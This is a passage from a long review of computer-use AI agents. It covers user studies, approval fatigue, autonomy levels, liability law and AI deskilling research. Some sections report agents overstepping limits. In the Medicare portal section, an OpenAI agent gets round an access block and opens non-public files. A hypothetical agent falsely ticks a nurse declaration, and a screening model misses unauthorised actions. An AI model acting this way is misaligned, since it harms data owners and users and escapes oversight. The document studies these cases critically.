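Shome and colleagues gave 31 people two tasks each to do with Operator or Manus. Most of the participants used chatbots often, but none had used an agent of this kind. They had to plan a three-day holiday, make slides for a short talk, or decide how to spend $2,000 on their own development, with 20 minutes for each task. Shome and colleagues had chosen tasks the agents could do, and participants mostly completed them.

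Participants rated the agents highly on a standard usability questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. For holiday planning, Operator averaged 88.8 and Manus 78.0. For slides, Manus averaged 90.6 and Operator 69.8. Yet 14 of the 31 people encountered at least one failure, such as a website that blocked the agent as a bot. Operator usually froze without an error message, and many users did not realise anything had gone wrong. One user blamed their own ignorance, as Lanier had said novices do.

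Some participants also misunderstood the controls. When Operator asked one participant to take over the browser and log in to a slide program, the participant thought they were supposed to make the slides. Another complained that the agent had planned a holiday without asking whether they wanted one bed or two. Several wanted to choose their own flights, because their preferences about air miles, stops and departure times depended on one another and were hard to write down. Participants asked for buttons to pause or stop the agent.

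The high scores show that people can like an agent they do not understand. Shome and colleagues suspected that novelty explained part of the enthusiasm. The study did not compare participants with people doing the same tasks by hand, so it cannot show whether the agents saved anyone work.

Maes had complained about this kind of design shortly before OpenAI released Operator. In an interview with Rogers, in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, she called the engineers building agents "extremely naive" about how people and computers interact. She said they were optimising the technology and neglecting the design for people, that agents were still easy to trick, and that users trusted their answers too readily. She remained optimistic about agents but warned that recklessness could bring on another "AI winter", a period when interest and funding collapse. Operator's silent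 failures support her complaint about design, though no such collapse had happened by October 2026.

Asking users may not reveal the most serious problems to designers. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 agents and interviewed eight practitioners to list what a designer has to decide. They then had 20 people book holiday rentals or shop online with a hidden researcher posing as an agent. Some tasks deliberately involved ambiguity, errors or high risks. The researchers sorted 612 of the participants' remarks by topic and put only three under safety. They may have sorted some worries about safety under other topics, such as control, or participants may have worried less because they were in a study.

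### Choices that users never saw

Someone in the 1997 audience asked how blind people would use a screen full of dots, and neither speaker had much of an answer. Agents now offer one, since a blind user can state a request and let the software operate the screen. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) lent a browser agent to four blind or low-vision people for a week and recorded their requests. In follow-up interviews, the researchers found that people took 42 seconds per task with the agent and 217 with a screen reader alone.

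According to the week's records, however, the agent correctly completed only 189 of the 484 tasks it reported finishing. It failed at 113. In the other 182, the request left a choice open, and the agent made it without asking. For example, when a participant asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water, several flavours tied for the lowest price, and the agent put one in the basket without mentioning the others or their ratings.

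In 95% of the ambiguous cases discussed in the interviews, participants had not realised there was a choice. The interviews covered only three such tasks per person, so the exact figure means little. But the finding points to a weakness in the pause button that Shome's participants wanted, because users have no reason to pause for a choice they do not know about.

Peng and colleagues therefore built Morae, an agent that pauses on its own. At each step, the model checks whether the request is ambiguous, for instance because several products fit it. If it is, the agent gathers enough detail for the user to make an informed choice, then stops and presents the options in a form that a screen reader can read. Otherwise it continues with the task.

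The researchers tested this on 256 tasks, half of which required a pause. For those, the agent succeeded only if it paused at the right step.

| Success rate | Morae | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that required a pause | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Tasks that did not | 44.8% | 55.5% |
| All tasks | 55.2% | 53.1% |

Morae did better when there was a choice to make and worse when there was none, so its overall lead was small. About 40% of its pauses were unnecessary or came too early, and it missed about 30% of the pauses it should have made.

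Ten other blind or low-vision people then used Morae, Operator and the original agent for tasks on a shopping site, a calendar and a word processor. With Morae, they completed an average of 5.5 tasks, compared with 3.9 with Operator, and made more choices that matched their preferences. All ten preferred Morae, although they took longer with it, averaging 129 seconds against 87. However, Morae also played a sound for each action and ran in the user's own browser, while Operator sent pictures of a remote browser, which screen readers could not read. These differences make it unclear how much of the benefit came from pausing.

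These agents ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models would probably make fewer outright mistakes. But being better at using websites would not help an agent work out which flavour someone likes. Maes's learning agents would have had a record of earlier purchases to go on, while a computer-use agent that starts afresh each time has to ask or guess.

### Plans that the user can edit

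A plan lets the user correct an agent before it acts. In Magentic-UI, the plan is a list of steps in ordinary language, which the user can rewrite, delete or add to. If the agent plans to buy a laptop charger from Amazon but the user knows that only the manufacturer sells the official one, she can change that step. Mozannar and colleagues considered writing plans as computer programs, which would be more flexible, but ordinary sentences are easier for most people to check.

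Twelve people tried Magentic-UI on three simultaneous tasks, which were ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and calculating the savings from aquarium passes. They often edited the agent's plans, mainly to add personal preferences, and most of those who commented thought the agent followed the plans well. But three reported that it had not applied their changes. When this happens, an editable plan can mislead users, because they see their corrections on the screen and may stop watching the agent.

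Mozannar and colleagues also tested Magentic-UI on 162 research questions, with a second language model playing the user and given notes on how to solve each question. Magentic-UI answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with the simulated user, although it asked for help in only 10% of the tasks. This is weak evidence about real people, because some of the gain came from the well-informed simulated user answering the questions itself. It supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks, when Magentic-UI had none to give.

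Correcting an agent halfway through is harder. If the user types that it has chosen the wrong hotel, it may draw up a new plan and repeat work it has already done. *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) divides the plan into completed steps, which the software never rewrites, and pending steps, which the user can change. She can edit a step, type an instruction or draw on a screenshot, for example to circle the right hotel when several look alike. The software then proposes a revised plan for her to approve. It also intervenes without being asked if the agent keeps repeating an action while the screen barely changes, which might have caught some of Operator's silent failures.

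Venkatesan and colleagues tested their agent on 38 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reportedly failed. Running alone, the agent failed or only partly succeeded on 26. The lead researcher then repeated those 26 with the agent, intervening about twice per task. This time, 17 succeeded completely, six succeeded partly and three still failed.

The researchers call this an upper bound because the person intervening knew the system far better than an ordinary user would. Their agent had also completed 12 of the 38 supposedly difficult tasks without help, so results evidently vary between systems or attempts, and some of the other 26 might have gone better on a second try. Rerunning those 26 without help would have shown how much the interventions added.

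Yang and colleagues object that a plan lists what the agent will do, whereas the user cares about what will change. If she wants to move a meeting but keep her flight, the plan has no step for leaving the flight alone. Their system, TaskVM, instead shows her what she wants changed, what must stay the same and what the applications currently display. It doesn't accept the agent's report that a task is complete until a verifier, which has no access to the agent's reasoning, has checked new screenshots. In the tests, however, the verifier and the agent ran on the same language model, so both could make the same mistake.

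This extends Shneiderman's objects of interest to work the user has delegated, but the measured gain was modest. TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent that used the same model without these checks. TaskVM also took more than twice as long.

Thirty-seven people then compared TaskVM with a chat interface. The researchers replayed recorded runs so that both interfaces produced the same outcomes, which helped isolate the effect of the display. People trusted TaskVM more and felt better able to recover from mistakes, although the agent had done no better. Norman had warned in 1994 that people can feel in control when they are not. The extra trust is justified only if the display also helps people notice and repair mistakes.

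### Why more approvals need not mean more control

One safeguard is to make the agent ask permission. Magentic-UI's developers labelled each type of action by whether it could be irreversible. The system always asks before uploading a file and never asks before scrolling. Some clicks can be undone and others can't, so a language model judges whether each click needs approval.

The 12 participants disagreed about how often the agent should ask for approval. Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping basket. Two found the number of requests about right, and two wanted more than were strictly necessary. Three were annoyed at having to approve changes to the plan that they had asked for themselves. The participants who mentioned payments wanted to approve them.

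An approval prevents a mistake only if three things happen:

chance of stopping a mistake = chance that the agent asks about it × chance that the user reads the request × chance that she recognises the problem

Suppose the agent booking the Lisbon trip asks for approval before each of 40 actions, one of which is a mistake. The user reads only one request in five, and if she reads the one about the mistake, she has a 50% chance of spotting the problem. Her chance of stopping the mistake is therefore 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. If the agent asks only three times, there might be an 80% chance that one of the requests covers the mistake, and she might read 90% of them. Her chance of stopping it rises to 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 36%. If each request also showed the alternatives, so that she spotted 80% of problems, her chance would be about 58%.

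These numbers are invented, but they show how extra requests can reduce control. People who keep approving harmless actions learn that reading the requests is a waste of time, a problem often called approval fatigue. A request can also be too narrow to judge on its own. A $640 flight and a $590 hotel may each seem reasonable but together exceed the budget. Some people also notice problems and let them pass. One participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that Magentic-UI had taken aquarium prices from an unofficial website.

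Data from a deployed product suggest that people move away from approving each step as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, examined use of the company's programming agent, Claude Code. New users let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows one message), compared with 5% for new users.

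Anthropic interpreted this as a shift in supervision from checking each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but a user who has turned off approvals can no longer refuse an action, so interruptions may partly replace refusals. People who distrust the agent are also less likely to become experienced users. And a traveller cannot get back an earlier fare the way programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their files.

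In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. Careful users would do the same if 93% of requests were harmless, so the figure doesn't show whether users were reading them. Researchers could find out by planting a few bad requests among the good ones. Anthropic responded to approval fatigue with an automatic mode, in which another model blocks actions that seem dangerous and allows the rest. In the company's own tests, that model missed 17% of 52 real actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. Users have fewer requests to read, but they now also depend on the screening model's judgement.

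### How much should the user hand over?

Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role. Applied to the Lisbon trip, they might look like this:

| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She searches and books, and the agent summarises hotel reviews when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | She picks the flight while the agent compares hotels, and either can take on more of the work |
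| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work and asks about her preferences, but she may not be able to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to her only for important steps, such as payment, or when it is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | The agent books everything while she watches, if she wants to |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer could make a highly capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a limited one run freely on a simple task. This usefully corrects the assumption that better agents need less supervision. They also suggest that an independent body could certify an agent's level of autonomy, so other developers know how it will behave.

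Certification would be harder than it appears from the table, because the level also depends on the user. Someone who approves every request without reading it turns a level 4 agent into a level 5 agent, regardless of its certification. Claude Code users could make a similar change by turning on automatic approval.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that the risks to people grow with the control that users give up. They accept that agents can be useful, and favour systems that leave people some control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People prevented a disaster by checking other warning systems.

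The example supports supervision by people who, like those involved, have evidence separate from the agent's own account. A user who approves a booking based on the agent's summary has no such evidence. The example is less useful for deciding how much autonomy to allow in ordinary tasks. Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run new code beyond the limits its developers set. A travel-booking agent with a spending limit and a short list of permitted websites would not meet that definition, even if it booked the whole trip alone.

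The argument for letting agents work unattended for longer is that people delegate tasks so they don't have to attend to them. One participant in the Magentic-UI study was uncomfortable with an unpredictable program acting for them, but said that watching it the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". Five of the 12 participants wanted to run tasks in the background. Venkatesan and colleagues accept that short, routine or low-risk tasks may need no supervision. Actual use is also moving towards longer runs. Anthropic found that the longest turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, although a typical turn still lasted less than a minute.

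Running time alone is a poor guide to whether an agent is making progress. On one set of web tasks, Magentic-UI took a median of 114 seconds when it succeeded and 237 seconds when it failed, probably because it kept trying new approaches. A user who leaves an agent running for hours therefore needs a way to learn that it is stuck.

How long an agent works and what it may do without asking are separate decisions. A traveller could let an agent compare flights to Lisbon all night without allowing it to pay for anything or give out her passport number. In the morning she could look at the five best flights, see why the agent ranked them in that order, and book one herself.

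## 1992 to 2026: Who answers for what an agent does

If the traveller to Lisbon had let her agent pay overnight and had woken up to a ticket she could not use, somebody would have had to bear the cost, and she might also have wanted to know whose fault it was. Researchers have argued since the early 1990s about whether people can hand over responsibility along with a task. Courts and legislators have had to decide who pays, although researchers still disagree.

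### Can a computer be to blame?

In 1992, Batya Friedman, who taught computer science at Colby College, and the psychologist Peter Kahn argued that computers cannot be moral agents. They reasoned that a moral agent must be able to form intentions, and they agreed with the philosopher John Searle that running a program does not give a computer intentions. They concluded that people remain responsible for what computers do.

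But they thought design could hide those people. A system can reduce its operators to a mechanical role, so that they no longer feel the outcome is theirs. It can also seem to make the decisions itself, because it has a human-like manner or because people defer to it. One of their examples was APACHE, a program that estimated whether patients in intensive care would survive. A doctor might begin by treating its estimates as advice. If they usually proved right, she would find it harder to justify overruling one, and the estimates might end up determining when treatment stopped, though nobody had chosen that. This worry doesn't depend on Searle, since someone who thought computers could have intentions might still object to a hospital where no doctor felt responsible for ending treatment.

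Friedman and Millett (1995), in *It's the Computer's Fault*, looked at whether people who understand computers blame them anyway. They interviewed 29 male computer science students at a Californian university for an hour and a half each. In one story, a computer error gave a cancer patient too much radiation. In another, an error led to a qualified job applicant being rejected. Each story had three versions: the computer worked with no human involvement, someone with little authority or expertise (such as a hospital orderly) operated it, or an expert (such as the patient's doctor) oversaw it.

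Seventy-nine percent of the students thought computers could make decisions, 45% thought they could have intentions, and 83% accepted at least one of these. Six students, about 21%, consistently blamed the computer for the error. Whether an orderly, a doctor or nobody was involved made no significant difference, but a difference would have been hard to detect with only six people blaming the computer.

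The 83% is less alarming than it looks. Every student who thought computers made decisions also thought they made them differently from people, and one explained that a computer decides by "a clear strict algorithm". When the students blamed the computer, 96% of their reasons were that it had played a part in the events that led to the harm. When they blamed people, 80% of their reasons were that someone had fallen short of a reasonable standard, for example through negligence. Blaming a computer for its part in the events, as one might blame an icy road for a crash, need not excuse the people involved.

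Another result gives more support to the worry about APACHE. When students excused the people involved, 41% of the reasons they gave were that those people had deferred to an authority, perhaps from habit or because the authority had more power or knowledge. People could defer in the same way to a program that is usually right. Friedman and Millett concluded that a system should make clear to its users which person is responsible for the consequences of using it.

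### What an agent can take from its user

Friedman then worked with Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher at Princeton, on what software does to its user's autonomy. Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996), in *User Autonomy*, defined this as the capability to act on one's own decisions, guided by one's own reasons, desires and goals. The following year, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1997), in *Software Agents and User Autonomy*, applied the idea to agents. Researchers already judged agents by qualities such as competence, efficiency and reliability. Friedman and Nissenbaum wanted them to consider autonomy as well, since an agent could have all the other qualities and still leave its user with less say. Their framework describes several ways in which software can do this:

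| Problem | How it undermines autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too little capability | The user cannot make the software do what she wants | A workstation for video calls has no simple switch to turn off the microphone, so she cannot be sure of a private moment |
| Too much complexity | The software can do it, but the steps demand too much memory or skill | She has to recall a long sequence of key presses to get a simple result |
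| Hidden workings | She needs to know how the software reached a result and cannot find out | A filter deletes some of her mail or leaves out news stories, and she cannot see on what basis |
| Misrepresentation | She has false beliefs about what the software does | The packaging describes abilities that the program lacks |

The third problem applies most directly to learning agents. Friedman and Nissenbaum credited researchers for building agents that explained their suggestions, as Maes's mail agent did. They objected that the rule behind a suggestion stayed hidden, so the user could not tell whether the agent was following her principles. Suppose the agent deletes a charity's appeal and explains this by showing her five earlier appeals that she deleted herself. It may have learned to delete mail from charities or to delete requests for money, and the second rule would also delete a message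 from her son asking for money.

Other software can also hide its workings from users. At a workshop that Friedman and Nissenbaum organised, one case concerned Macintosh installers, which added, moved and deleted files automatically. The user did not know which files had gone where, so she could not fully undo the installation. Installers follow fixed instructions and learn nothing, so the case supports Maes's view that agents share their problems with other software.

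Friedman and Nissenbaum accepted that designers must sometimes limit users' autonomy, for instance to stop a malicious user or a well-meaning one with poor judgement. Their framework is about what users can do, but it also bears on blame, because it is hard to blame someone for a result if she could not find out what the program was doing or had no practical way to stop it.

### The nurse's discount

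In 1997 Shneiderman argued that calling software autonomous encourages people to blame it for human failures, and Maes answered that users should be responsible for agents as they are for any other software. Both positions are harder to accept when the user could not have foreseen the problem. Suppose a woman asks an agent to find her a hotel room for under $150. It finds a cheap rate for hospital staff and books it by ticking a box to confirm that she is a nurse. She did not ask for a false statement and had no reason to expect one, but when she arrives, the hotel demands the full price and a penalty.

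Shneiderman is right that the word "agent" can serve as an excuse. "The agent decided to do it" leaves out the people who trained it, tested it and let it submit forms that its user had not seen. Calling a program autonomous gives it "the right to be quirky", as Lanier put it. But calling it a tool would not have helped the user foresee the false statement, and might even count against her, because people normally answer for what they do with their tools.

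Maes is right that ordinary software also surprises its users, but that doesn't make users responsible for every surprise. If a spreadsheet program adds up a column wrongly, most people would blame the company that made it. A fault is harder to identify in an agent, because no programmer specified what it should do with a particular form, and the method that led to a bad booking may also have produced a hundred good ones. In *Liability for Autonomous Agent Design* (1999), Heckman and Wobbrock argued that autonomous agents differ in kind from conventional software, and surveyed the grounds on which their designers might be liable, including negligence and misrepresentation.

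Who should pay is a separate question from who is to blame. The woman did nothing wrong, but it seems fair for her to pay the ordinary price, since she will sleep in the room. There is a good case for making the developer pay the penalty, because the developer was in a better position to prevent the false statement, for example by having the agent show her any personal declaration before submitting it. If she had seen the box and approved it, she should pay the penalty herself. If she had clicked "approve" on the fortieth request of the evening without reading it, it would be less clear who should pay.

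### Contracts that nobody read

American contract law dealt with part of this before such agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that 49 states have adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action, or responds to one, without a person reviewing it. The definition covers both an online shop's checkout and Kasbah, the program from Maes's laboratory that haggled over second-hand books. Under the act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or looked at the terms.

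In their comments, the drafters call an electronic agent a tool and say that whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce programs able to learn from experience and change their own instructions, and they expected courts to adjust the definition if that happened.

The act lets people undo some mistakes. If a shopper types 30 when she wants 3 chargers, and the shop's program gives her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can cancel if she tells the shop promptly, follows reasonable instructions for returning the chargers and has not benefited from them. The rule gives shops a reason to show a confirmation page, the kind of safeguard Shneiderman would have wanted. But it covers only a person who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's program. If her own agent orders the 30 chargers, she has to rely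 on the general law of mistake, and the shop can reply that it showed a confirmation page, even though only the agent processed it.

### The airline's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the program belonged to the seller. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the site ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

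Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a page or the chatbot. The tribunal also saw no reason for Moffatt to check one part of the website against another. It awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

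The airline made almost exactly the excuse that Shneiderman feared, and the tribunal rejected it. But the decision does not bind other courts, and the facts were simple because one company chose the chatbot, put it on its website and could have tested its answers. The case offers little guidance when the customer brings an agent supplied by a different company.

### Whose agent is in the shop?

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity has that structure. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser whose optional assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of secretly entering customers' accounts and ignoring requests to stop. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity replied that Amazon objected because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. If Perplexity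 is right, the case is partly about Lanier's old question of how sellers will reach people who shop through agents.

In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon while the case continued. According to a law firm's analysis, Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the court reasoned that once a website has forbidden agents to enter its users' accounts, continued access may break the law even if the user gave permission. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) notes that stays kept the order from taking effect during the appeal.

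The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law. At the hearing, one judge suggested that the customer might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter. Another asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a report on Stockopedia.

Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes how the assistant works:

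1. The customer asks it to find an item.
2. The browser on her computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The assistant sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers send back instructions about what to do next, and the browser on her computer carries them out.

Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's directly. On 4 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned the order. The court held that the customer accesses Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not access them merely by sending instructions to her browser. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

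Shneiderman would have approved of the word "tool", which he preferred partly because it keeps people responsible. But the court attributed the access to the customer, who chose only the task. The steps came from Perplexity's servers, in instructions she never saw. Shneiderman had in mind a very different operator, one who accepts responsibility because she can see and control what happens.

The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, such as under tort law, which covers negligence and other civil wrongs. It also noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where that leaves Perplexity's users, since Amazon might pursue them for breaking those terms or even under the anti-hacking laws. He also expects courts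 to look more closely at how much the suppliers of agents do for their users. The law would treat a supplier that did enough as the one acting, but nobody knows yet how much is enough.

Shumaker, another law firm, points out that the court relied on the particular arrangement of browser, assistant and servers, so a system's design could matter more than whether anyone calls it an agent. If the same assistant ran in a browser on Perplexity's own computers, its user might type the same request and get the same chargers, but the legal argument about access would be quite different.

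On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then amended its complaint, alleging that Perplexity had told the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers showed. Amazon also blocked Muse, an AI product from Meta, from its shop. At a hearing in November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable, according to *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported the latest ruling on 1 December: the judge rejected part of the amended complaint but let Amazon try to prove its claims about the assistant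 on iPhones and iPads.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, refused an OpenAI agent some information. The agent found a way around the block and opened non-public files, which nobody had asked it to do. OpenAI was both the developer and the user in this case, because it was testing an unreleased model by having it research public spending on medicine. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister as calling the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI learned of the incident in August but did not notify the government until September.

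An OpenAI spokesperson told Information Age that "our models took actions we did not intend". That sentence could serve as the excuse Shneiderman warned about, because it presents the models as the ones that acted. But OpenAI did not rely on it. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), he said that "we should have handled our responsibilities better" and that OpenAI should have informed the government sooner.

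It would have been hard for OpenAI to blame anyone else, because it had built the agent, set the task and run the test, with no customer involved. Kwon suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites, which may be sensible advice but does not make the portal's owner responsible for the break-in. Accepting responsibility in public is also different from being legally liable. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the government was still considering whether the incident had broken Australian law.

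Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. Nobody can hold a company to account for an incident they don't know about, and the only party that knew about this one was OpenAI, the company that owed an apology for it. Shneiderman's complaint that designers rarely let people monitor what agents do therefore applies to outsiders too. The government was considering a duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes the episode as adding to the case for an AI safety law in 2027.

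### Laws that rule out the excuse

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's argument would fail under this law. But defendants can still present evidence about what they could have foreseen and about other people's share of the fault. In the nurse's discount case, the woman could say she had no way to expect a false statement, and the hotel could ask the developer whether its tests had ever found one. The law stops both the woman and the developer from blaming the agent, but it doesn't decide which of them is responsible.

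The European Union has made it easier to claim against the developer for some kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Someone harmed by a defective program will not have to prove that its maker was negligent. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss, so it would not help the traveller to Lisbon recover the price of her ticket. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, which would have helped people bring claims that depend on fault.

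## 2023 to 2026: Evidence on skill, dependence and human-like manner

A traveller who lets an agent book her trip will soon notice if the ticket is useless, but she may not notice that she has become worse at planning trips or quicker to accept what a program tells her. Lanier argued in 1995 that agents change people in such ways, and Maes replied in 1997 that a driver who leaves repairs to a mechanic doesn't need to learn about engines. Neither offered measurements. Researchers have since measured such effects, but mostly with tools that help with a single task, so the results apply only indirectly to agents that work alone for hours.

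When software does the work, a person can lose a skill she had or never acquire it. Researchers have to test people before and after they start relying on the software to show a loss, and compare beginners with and without its help to show that it prevents learning.

### Doctors working without their AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish clinics introduced AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen, but used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found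 adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after.

The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). They had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so another change that winter could explain it. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination hardly changed, but they were too rare for the study to detect a modest difference. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that AI had deskilled clinicians.

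*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI.

| Examinations that found a growth | Before AI | During the AI period | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 22.4% (AI off) | No data |
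| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% (AI on) | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% (AI on) | 36.3% |

The Norwegian study counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of confirmed adenomas, so the levels are not comparable between countries. Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a lasting fall as large as the Polish one seems unlikely in that group, but a smaller one is possible.

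Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the doctors were still using AI on other days. The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to rely on the software, since it made no measurable difference to them even when it was on. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with its help but kept no significant gain afterwards. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest effect on their learning.

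### Beginners with the answer at hand

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to write code with Trio, a software library that was new to them. They randomly gave some an AI assistant that would produce the correct code on request. The AI group finished the coding about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily have been chance. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, on which the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67% (p = 0.01). The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and why. Programmers need that skill to supervise an agent.

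Anthropic, which published the study, also broke the AI group down by how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
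| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The seven people who asked the AI only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as people without AI. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so better programmers may have been more likely to ask about concepts. The quiz came straight after the task, so it did not measure what anyone would remember a month later.

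Other experiments varied the tool itself. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported on nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students who practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. An ordinary chat version raised practice scores by 48%, but those students then scored 17% lower in an exam without AI than students who had never had it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely prevented the lower exam scores. The same year, Gregory Kestin and colleagues reported that 194 physics students at Harvard learned more than twice as much from a specially built AI tutor as from an active-learning class, and in less time. Teachers had carefully prepared that tutor, and the tests again came soon after the lessons.

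*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) likewise concludes that results depend heavily on how people interact with the AI. It adds that companies' usage data cover far more people than any experiment but record only what people do with AI, which shows little about what they learn.

AI may also make people less willing to struggle with a problem. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. AI improved performance in the short term, but people then did worse without it and were more likely to give up. Liu's explanation, which is a conjecture, is that AI leads people to expect immediate answers. People might also give up because working unaided seems pointless just after a program has done the same work in seconds.

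*PAUSE* (2026), which proposes a tool to help people reflect on their use of AI, describes similar evidence from ordinary schoolwork, drawn from an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could solve, and they remembered less in later supervised tests. Nobody assigned these students to use ChatGPT, so the timing suggests that it caused these changes but cannot prove it.

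### The essay study that Maes co-wrote

Maes co-wrote the most publicised study of this kind, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). In three sessions, 54 people wrote essays while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tools. The ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain areas and felt the least ownership of their essays. According to figures reproduced in a blog post, *Seriously?*, 15 of the 18 could not quote correctly from their essays, compared with two in each of the other groups.

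In a fourth session, 18 of the participants switched conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT and now wrote unaided showed reduced brain connectivity in two frequency bands. Kosmyna and colleagues used the term "cognitive debt" for a disadvantage that builds up as people rely on AI.

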